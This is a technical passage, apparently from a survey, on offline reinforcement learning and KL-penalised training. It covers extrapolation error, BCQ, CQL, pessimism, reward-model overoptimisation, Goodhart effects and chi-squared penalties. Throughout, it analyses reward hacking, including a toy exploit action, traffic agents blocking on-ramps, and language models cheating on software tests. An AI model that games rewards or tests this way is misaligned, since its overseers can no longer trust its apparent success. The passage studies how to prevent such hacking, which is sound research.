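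Each entry in the record consists of a state $s$, the action $a$ taken there, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The record may come from a person, a script or another agent, whose policy is called the base policy. The simplest method, known as behavioural cloning or plain imitation, is to copy the recorded actions. Offline RL also uses the rewards, so it can learn which recorded actions worked best and combine the good parts of several mediocre attempts.

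### How the maximum favours overestimated actions

Many offline methods learn an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. For each recorded step, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The record supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including ones that no one took there. A neural network still outputs a number for such an action, and the record contains no data that could show the number is wrong.

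Some of these estimates will be too high and others too low, and taking the maximum favours the ones that are too high. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision and noisy rewards. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of $N$ recorded rewards is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Suppose one action is truly worth 1 and appears 100 times, so its estimate is off by about 0.1, while ten other actions are worth 0 and appear once each. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten others averages about 1.5. It beats the good action's estimate about 82% of the time, so the learner usually picks a bad action because it has so little data on it.

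In longer tasks the error spreads, because an overestimate in one state raises the target for the state before it. If the maximum adds an error of 0.5 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the estimates end up about 50 too high.

An agent that can act will try an action it has overrated, receive a low reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). Missing data is the most obvious cause. Estimates can also go wrong when the record has too few examples of an action whose results vary randomly, or when training concentrates on common actions but the new policy prefers rare ones.

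Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same growing record, but only one chose the recorded actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps from an expert soon favoured actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew out of control. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar result on Atari games, where the existing offline algorithms did worse than the policy that produced their data.

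### Choosing only among likely actions

One remedy is to take the maximum over fewer actions. In a small environment, Fujimoto and colleagues take it only over the actions recorded for state $s'$. They prove that if an action always has the same result in a given state and the record consists of whole runs, this method finds the best policy made up of recorded actions, and that this policy does at least as well as the base policy from any recorded state.

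In larger environments states rarely recur, so their main algorithm, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), relies on a learned imitation of the base policy. BCQ chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative network trained on the record proposes $n$ actions of the kind that the base policy takes in similar states.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$, in the direction that raises its estimated value.
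3. The agent takes the candidate with the highest $Q$.

BCQ also trains two separate value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate, which reduces the value it assigns to unfamiliar future states. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the agent imitates the recorded behaviour. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$ expands to cover the whole range of actions, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its extrapolation error.

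For a short list of actions, a probability floor has much the same effect. In the five-action table, a 5% floor excludes the reward hack D and the good but untried E, leaving A, B and C. The agent picks C and gets a true value of 3, about twice the copier's average of 1.467.

The outcome depends heavily on where the designer sets the floor. At 10%, C falls just below it and the agent gets 2 from B. At 0.1% or lower, D passes and the agent gets −30. If the generative network wrongly gave D a probability of 6% in some state, even the 5% floor would not exclude it.

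On simulated robots, BCQ matched or beat the policy that generated its data in every task. Plain imitation beat BCQ only when the data came from an expert. In another test, the expert acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this demonstrator after training on only 100,000 steps, while imitation and ordinary deep RL both did badly.

### Lowering the values of untried actions

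Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) leave every action available in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and change the value estimates instead. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) looks for the $Q$ that minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

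Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the record, $\beta$ gives the probability of each action in the record, and $y$ is the usual target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what the current policy would do next. The squared term makes the estimates fit the record, as in ordinary Q-learning.

The first term lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that the designer usually bases on the policy being trained or on the actions with the highest current estimates. Those estimates are the most likely to be too high. The second term raises the values of recorded actions in proportion to how often they occur. For an action that is equally common under $\mu$ and in the record, the two terms cancel. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of both terms relative to the fit. In the version that Kumar and colleagues mostly use, $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$ replaces the first term.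 This is a smooth version of the maximum, so it lowers the highest values most.

For a single decision, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact solution:

$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right).$$

In the five-action table, suppose for simplicity that $\mu$ gives each action a probability of 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, A gets a value of 1.07, B 2.03, C 2.90 and D −13.9. Nothing in the record stops the value of E from falling without limit. The agent picks C, as it did with the 5% floor. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.015, D still has the highest value. Between about 0.74 and 3 the agent picks B, and above 3 it picks A, the most common action and the least valuable of the three ordinary ones.

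CQL's lower bound applies to the value of a policy as a whole, so CQL can still overestimate a common action, as it does with A, whose value of 1.07 is higher than its actual reward of 1. Averaged over $\mu$, though, the values can only go down. When $\mu$ is the agent's own policy, Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its real value in recorded states, provided $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. They chose this weaker guarantee because a lower bound on every action would make the estimates needlessly low. For the full learning algorithm, the guarantee also requires the policy to change slowly between updates.

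The estimate drops further as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour. Without sampling error, the drop at a single step is proportional to the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the recorded behaviour. Like KL divergence, this measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this drop makes CQL too cautious when good actions are rare. On records that mixed expert and random behaviour, CQL's performance fell as the random share rose.

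### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism means judging an action by a low estimate among those the evidence leaves plausible. CQL is a form of pessimism, and so is BCQ's preference for the lower of two estimates. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about whole world-models, whereas Jin and colleagues apply pessimism to each action's value. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the task, estimating the value of every action and subtracting a penalty $\Gamma$. The designer must choose $\Gamma$ so that, with high probability, no estimate is off by more than its penalty.

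In the example with eleven actions, $2/\sqrt{N}$ is a reasonable penalty. It lowers the good action's estimate by 0.2, to about 0.8, and each poor action's estimate by 2. A poor action now outranks the good one only if its single recorded reward was above about 2.8. The chance of this happening for at least one of the ten poor actions is about 3%, compared with 82% without the penalty.

For a single decision the guarantee takes one line to prove. If $\hat a$ is the action that the agent picks, $a^*$ the best action, $V$ the real value and $\hat V$ the estimate, then

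$$V(\hat a) \ge \hat V(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \ge \hat V(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \ge V(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*).$$

The outer steps hold because no estimate is off by more than $\Gamma$, and the middle one because the agent picks the highest lowered estimate. For a task with $H$ steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

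This sum includes only the penalties along the best policy's path. In a single decision, 100 recorded examples of the best action limit the loss to 0.4, and 10,000 limit it to 0.04, however poorly the record covers the bad actions. If the record hardly covers the best policy, the limit is too loose to be useful. Jin and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee a much tighter limit for a class of environments with a simple linear structure.

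The theorem assumes that the recorded rewards are the right ones. With the same penalty of $2/\sqrt{N}$, a single recording of D would typically be enough for the agent to choose it, because $6 - 2 = 4$ and C can't do better than about 3. This kind of pessimism protects against actions whose reward the agent doesn't know, so it doesn't help with D, whose recorded reward is the wrong one.

A probability floor and CQL do better here because they penalize D for being rare, even when the record contains a thousand examples. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the $\alpha$ needed for CQL's lower bound shrinks as the record grows. In the table, a designer who kept lowering $\alpha$ for that reason would eventually go below 0.015, and CQL would then choose D. The bound would still be correct, since it concerns the proxy reward.

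### Good behaviour under wrong rewards

Offline agents can still perform surprisingly well when trained on a badly wrong reward. For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many on records whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. The table gives some of the agents' scores, measured by the true reward, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. ATAC is an offline algorithm proven to be pessimistic.

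| Record | Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, medium and expert | CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Walker, medium quality | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

In the first row, agents trained on the opposite of the true reward scored higher than both the base policy (44.3) and plain imitation (53.3). They also stayed upright for almost the full 1,000 steps, while the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average.

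The explanation is that the data don't show what happens after a fall, because recording stops there. Li and colleagues also removed the falls themselves from the data with wrong rewards. A pessimistic agent assigns low value to situations outside the data, so it tries to stay in recorded situations for as long as possible, which the hopper can only do by not falling. In these data, the runs that lasted longest also covered the most ground.

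Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises its given reward under the constraint that it stays within the record over the long term. They call a record positively biased if every policy that does well on this constrained problem also does well by the true reward. Offline RL is "doubly robust", in their phrase, because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the record is positively biased.

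The records in the second and third rows of the table have too little of this bias. When many policies contribute to a record, an agent can stay within it in many ways, some of them poor. The cheetah's runs all last exactly 1,000 steps, so surviving to the end doesn't indicate a good run, and the agent needs the reward to tell good runs from bad ones. An agent can learn more from a more varied record if the reward is right, but the record gives less protection against a wrong reward.

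CQL's collapse in the last row probably has another cause. When Li and colleagues gave CQL the true reward but removed the falls, it scored only 2.1. They suspect training became unstable without a signal for the end of a run.

The positive results are better than a designer could expect, for two reasons. Li and colleagues tuned up to four settings for each combination of algorithm, record and reward by testing the agents on the true task, which is impossible for someone who has only the wrong reward. Cutting out the falls also required knowing that falls are bad. Designers often do know this, which suggests a practical use. On 16 tasks from a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues deleted every step that incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. It kept within the cost limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised algorithm on each task, but in tasks that involved moving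 in circles it exceeded the limit by up to six times.

This protects against a misspecified reward when the reward hack is outside the record or leads out of it. It fails when the hack is in the record, as D is, unless somebody recognises and deletes it first. If designers trained an agent on logs from a model that cheats in half of its runs, as one model did in Gray Swan's tests, cheating would be one of the actions most familiar to the agent. Li and colleagues similarly warn that a new reward may not correct social biases already in the data.

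### What caution costs compared with imitation

Plain imitation doesn't need to estimate the value of untried actions, so it's the natural alternative to a conservative learner. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in theory, for tasks in which the total reward of a run is at most 1. Let $H$ be the effective length of the task, $N$ the size of the record, $|S|$ the number of states, and $C^*$ the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the record contains that action in that state. If the best policy produced the record, $C^*$ is 1.

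One upper bound on imitation's loss contains the term $(C^*-1)H/2$, which does not shrink with more data. The main term in the bound for conservative offline RL is about $\sqrt{C^*|S|H/N}$, which approaches zero as the record grows. When the demonstrations are perfect and the task has no other helpful structure, neither approach can beat the other by much. Offline RL has an advantage if the agent starts from different situations than the expert did, or if only a few moments in the task are critical, such as passing through a narrow doorway.

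Their experiments with simulated robot arms compared CQL and imitation on equal amounts of data. These are the success rates:

| Task | Imitation, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

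Untuned CQL was no better than imitation overall. Careful tuning using only the recorded data roughly doubled its success rate. The quality of the data made an even larger difference, and CQL learned more from a noisy expert than from a better one. The noisy expert's failed attempts included the results of small mistakes, so CQL could learn to avoid or correct them. In a large maze with expert data, however, imitation succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did, even after tuning.

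These results are in tension with the survival-instinct result. Adding failures to the record makes the agent more capable if the reward is right, because the reward marks them as failures, but if the reward is wrong, they become familiar options that the agent has no reason to avoid.

### Conservative methods on newer benchmarks

CQL became known in 2020 for its results on D4RL, the benchmark that also supplied the hopper, walker and cheetah records. On a walker record that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 91.1 and imitation scored 0.7. On a hopper record that mixed medium and expert behaviour, they scored about the same, with 111.0 for CQL and 111.9 for imitation. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL as saturated since 2024 and uses a harder benchmark, OGBench.

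Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench* from 85 datasets of simulated walking, object handling and drawing. The agent has to reach a given goal, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of blocks. The recorded behaviour does not demonstrate the target task, so an agent that copies whole runs will often fail (*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, 2026).

It is unclear how CQL compares with other methods on OGBench because major comparisons omit it. Park and colleagues name it among the ideas that had a major impact on the field, but don't include it in their six reference algorithms. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also leaves CQL out of its comparison of 13 methods.

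Other ways of avoiding untried actions are still in use. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), for example, estimates the value of the better recorded actions without evaluating unrecorded ones. In a large maze in the *Recursive Value Learning* comparison, IQL reached the goal 34% of the time, basic imitation 25%, and a stronger form of imitation 71%, the highest of any method. On a task in another environment, the stronger form of imitation scored only 13%, while a method that learns which states tend to follow from which actions scored 87%. How much performance suffers from staying close to the data evidently varies a great deal with the task and the algorithm.

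Some of the newest methods, like BCQ, combine a generative model of recorded actions with a separate value estimate. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the value estimate to steer the generative model while the agent acts. On one block-moving task, this method succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for FQL, an earlier method that also combines the two.

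Much of what OGBench tests is the ability to join pieces of different recorded runs, up to 24 of them in the longest puzzles. An agent can therefore do something new using only familiar actions. This is useful, but it also means that checking each action separately cannot rule out a long plan that no demonstrator would have carried out. If an agent takes ten actions in a row that each just pass a 5% probability floor, the base policy would produce that sequence only about once in ten trillion attempts.

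## Penalising distance from a trusted policy

A probability floor of 5% forbids an action that the base policy takes 4% of the time and allows one that it takes 6% of the time. A penalty on distance from the base policy avoids this sharp cutoff. The agent may take any action that the base policy might take, but it loses more reward the further its behaviour departs from the base policy's.

Such a penalty became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. Unlike an offline learner, the language model receives a score for each of its responses, so the main danger is that the scores are wrong.

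### The best policy under the penalty

Developers usually measure the distance by KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $b$ in a single state, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}.$$

Suppose the base policy turns left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and a new policy turns each way half the time. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$ nats, or 0.74 bits with logarithms to base 2. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the average amount of evidence an observer gets, from watching the new policy act, about which of the two policies is acting. If the base policy never turned right, one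 right turn would prove that the new policy was acting, and the divergence would be infinite.

Always doing something that the base policy does with probability $p$ takes $\ln(1/p)$ nats of KL divergence. The divergence adds up over a sequence. An average of 0.01 nats per word comes to 10 nats over 1,000 words, enough to guarantee an outcome that the base policy produces once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total for a whole conversation instead of the average per token (a word or part of one).

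With penalty weight $\lambda$, the agent maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)r(a) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,b)$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Add a multiplier $\mu$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero:

$$r(a) - \lambda\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0.$$

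Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{b(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} b(a')\,e^{r(a')/\lambda}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

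The agent multiplies each base probability by a positive number, so an action with probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. A limit on total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions, doesn't rule out such actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent may move only a fixed total variation distance from the base policy, only the actions with the highest estimated value become more likely. In the five-action table, an agent with a limit of 0.1 would take D, the reward hack, in about 10% of cases even if the base policy never took it. KL divergence would rule D out if the base policy gave it zero probability, but a learned imitation of a trusted person rarely does.

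In the table, the base policy does occasionally take D, so the outcome depends on $\lambda$:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of D | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.8% | 4.73 | 5.07 | −21.14 |
| 1 | 6.5% | 0.49 | 2.32 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.03 | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| Copying the base policy | 0.1% | 0 | 1.50 | 1.467 |

No value of $\lambda$ brings the true value above about 1.53, which is barely better than copying. When $\lambda$ is below about 1.95, the agent does worse than the policy it started from, although its proxy reward keeps rising as $\lambda$ falls. The exponential factor that makes C more attractive than A makes D even more attractive. The 5% floor, which excludes D, does better, with a true value of 3.

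### Overoptimising a reward model

The table's pattern, in which the true value rises a little and then collapses, also appears in real language models. The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

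They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other, best-of-$n$, draws $n$ responses from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the base policy is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

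The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For RL, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

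Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could optimise them harder before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

RL also reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. A limit of 10 nats therefore doesn't provide a fixed amount of safety. Much of a method's divergence can come from changes that don't affect quality, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

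In these experiments, adding a KL penalty to RL did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have, and left a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful mainly to someone who already knows roughly where to stop.

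These results come from GPT-3 models and a simulated judge, so their exact numbers are now of historical interest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for some kinds of reward error, a developer who can't find the peak can't ensure safety even by keeping the divergence tiny. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

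The proxy reward can be modelled as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The important property of $X$ is how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so occasional values are very large, as with financial returns.

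Suppose that under the base policy the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is heavy-tailed. The probability of an error above a million is then $10^{-18}$. If the agent raises this to one in 100,000, its average proxy reward goes up by at least 10, since $10^{-5} \times 10^6 = 10$, while its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0003 nats. Targeting even larger and rarer errors would give the same gain with less divergence. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats, and targeting larger errors would not reduce it.

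For any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy gets as much proxy reward as you like with as little divergence from the base policy as you like. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy's true value is about the same as the base policy's, because the two behave alike almost all the time. If instead the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues find a similar weakness in another form of optimisation, where an agent picks at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold.

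Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have moved the chatbot 13 nats from its original policy and raised the average score by about 0.03. But no search can cover all possible texts, and future rewards, such as a trading agent's profits, could well be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward prevents the problem, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

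The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. It does not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured, which should not have happened if errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think that error and value are dependent, so that the features that lead the reward model to overrate a response also make the response worse. Action D in the five-action table follows the same pattern.

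### Chi-squared divergence over the states visited

KL divergence is cheap to exploit because its cost grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an action a thousand times more likely adds only 6.9 to that logarithm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence instead, which grows with the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)} - 1\right).$$

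A policy that always takes D has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the trusted policy but a chi-squared divergence of 999. In the heavy-tailed example, the step with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. The chi-squared penalty gives this protection as long as the errors have finite variance.

Their other change is to compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe the states and actions each policy visits over time. KL penalties usually compare the action probabilities in each state, which can miss a slow drift. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy looks almost the same at every step, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range, in states the base policy would hardly ever reach. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response,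 but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reward $\rho$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $\rho > 0$ over the states and actions the base policy visits. Write $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ for the changes in average proxy and true reward compared with the base policy, and $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Then, for any policy that stays within what the base policy might do,

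$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Maximising the right-hand side means maximising the proxy reward minus $\sigma_U\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Whenever the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can give such a guarantee in general.

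The five-action table has a correlation of 0.37. With the recommended penalty weight, the agent takes B 58% of the time, C 41% and D 1.1%, for a true value of 2.07, above the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 1.78. Under this penalty, an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds some threshold, rather than exponentially, so D gets a much smaller boost for the same improvement in B and C.

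However, the designer has to know the correlation. A sample of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing no example of D. In such a sample, the proxy and true rewards agree perfectly, so the recommended penalty weight is zero. With no penalty, the agent takes D every time.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five environments with a known reward hack. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the proxy is average speed, and self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway moves faster. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

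| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

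Every penalty prevented the collapse shown in the "no penalty" column. Basing the penalty on states visited made the largest difference, especially for glucose, where the usual KL penalty did not improve on the base policy. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared over KL is smaller than the variation between training runs.

The comparison overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best of several penalty weights using the true reward, which a designer would not have. The chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of weights, but it is harder to compute. A neural network must learn to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's, and the penalty is only as good as that network. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

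### When the penalty holds an agent back

A base policy can also be overconfident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained simulated robots with a KL penalty towards a network that imitated an expert. The network should have been uncertain in states unlike the demonstrations, but its predicted actions had almost no spread. The penalty includes the squared difference between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the base policy's variance. With a difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, that term alone comes to 1,250 nats. The penalty therefore pulled the robots hardest towards the network's predictions where those predictions were worst, which made training slow and unstable. Using a base policy whose uncertainty grew away from the demonstrations fixed the problem, and the robots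 learned much better.

Developers of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, had a different complaint. They train many of these models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or tests the code and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The dominant algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It originally included a KL penalty towards the base model.

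The training objective of *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, has no such penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in omitting it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, in which a model may have to move far from its starting point.

Other developers kept the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) applies it at every token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects GRPO's estimate of the divergence and reports that the best penalty strength depends on the domain, and that mathematics often does better with a weak penalty or none. This makes sense if the penalty's purpose is to guard against a wrong reward, because a program can check a mathematical answer with little error.

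Even recipes that keep the penalty may make it very weak. *Euston* (2026), a recipe for making a model less sycophantic about false mathematical statements, uses a weight of 0.001 and acknowledges that this leaves the model free to move far from its base. With a reward of 0 or 1, an agent that followed the penalised objective exactly would accept up to 1,000 nats of divergence to turn a certain failure into a certain success. GRPO rescales rewards, so the actual limit differs.

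Some KL penalties keep the agent close to a recent version of itself rather than to a trusted policy. The GRPO experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used such a penalty, and when rewards were rare, training collapsed without it. This kind of penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves.

Dropping the penalty for moving away from the base model matters more when the program that checks answers can be fooled, as software tests can. Under a reward of 0 or 1, the closed-form policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a problem by the same factor. If 2% of the base model's passing answers exploit a flaw in the tests, 2% of the trained model's passing answers will too, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Without the penalty, every policy that always passes scores equally well, including one that always cheats, so nothing in the objective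 keeps the share at 2%. The penalty doesn't help on a problem that the base model can pass only by cheating, because all of the trained model's passing answers will be cheats too.

### The dispute over the base model's ceiling

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concluded that removing the penalty had mostly not let reasoning models discover new abilities, which suggests that the penalty was not what kept them close to their base models. The paper used a measure called pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

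The trained models were clearly better on single attempts. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. But with tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

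Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark, and found that the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the curve at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty in their own comparison of algorithms, and the ceiling was still there. Adding a weak penalty lowered the ceiling. Accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same, but pass@128 dropped a lot. RL is conservative here even without a penalty, because it can only reinforce answers that the model happens to produce, and it has no correct answer to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails.

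ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training, is the best-known counterexample and reportedly expands the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined the released ProRL v2 model and 19 others, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and split each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing more often within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, minus the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At the token limit used to train ProRL v2, the model's whole gain on physics came from finishing in time. A problem counts as new more easily if the base model has to fail only eight times rather than 256, so if anything Yang's method should overstate how many new problems the models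 can solve.

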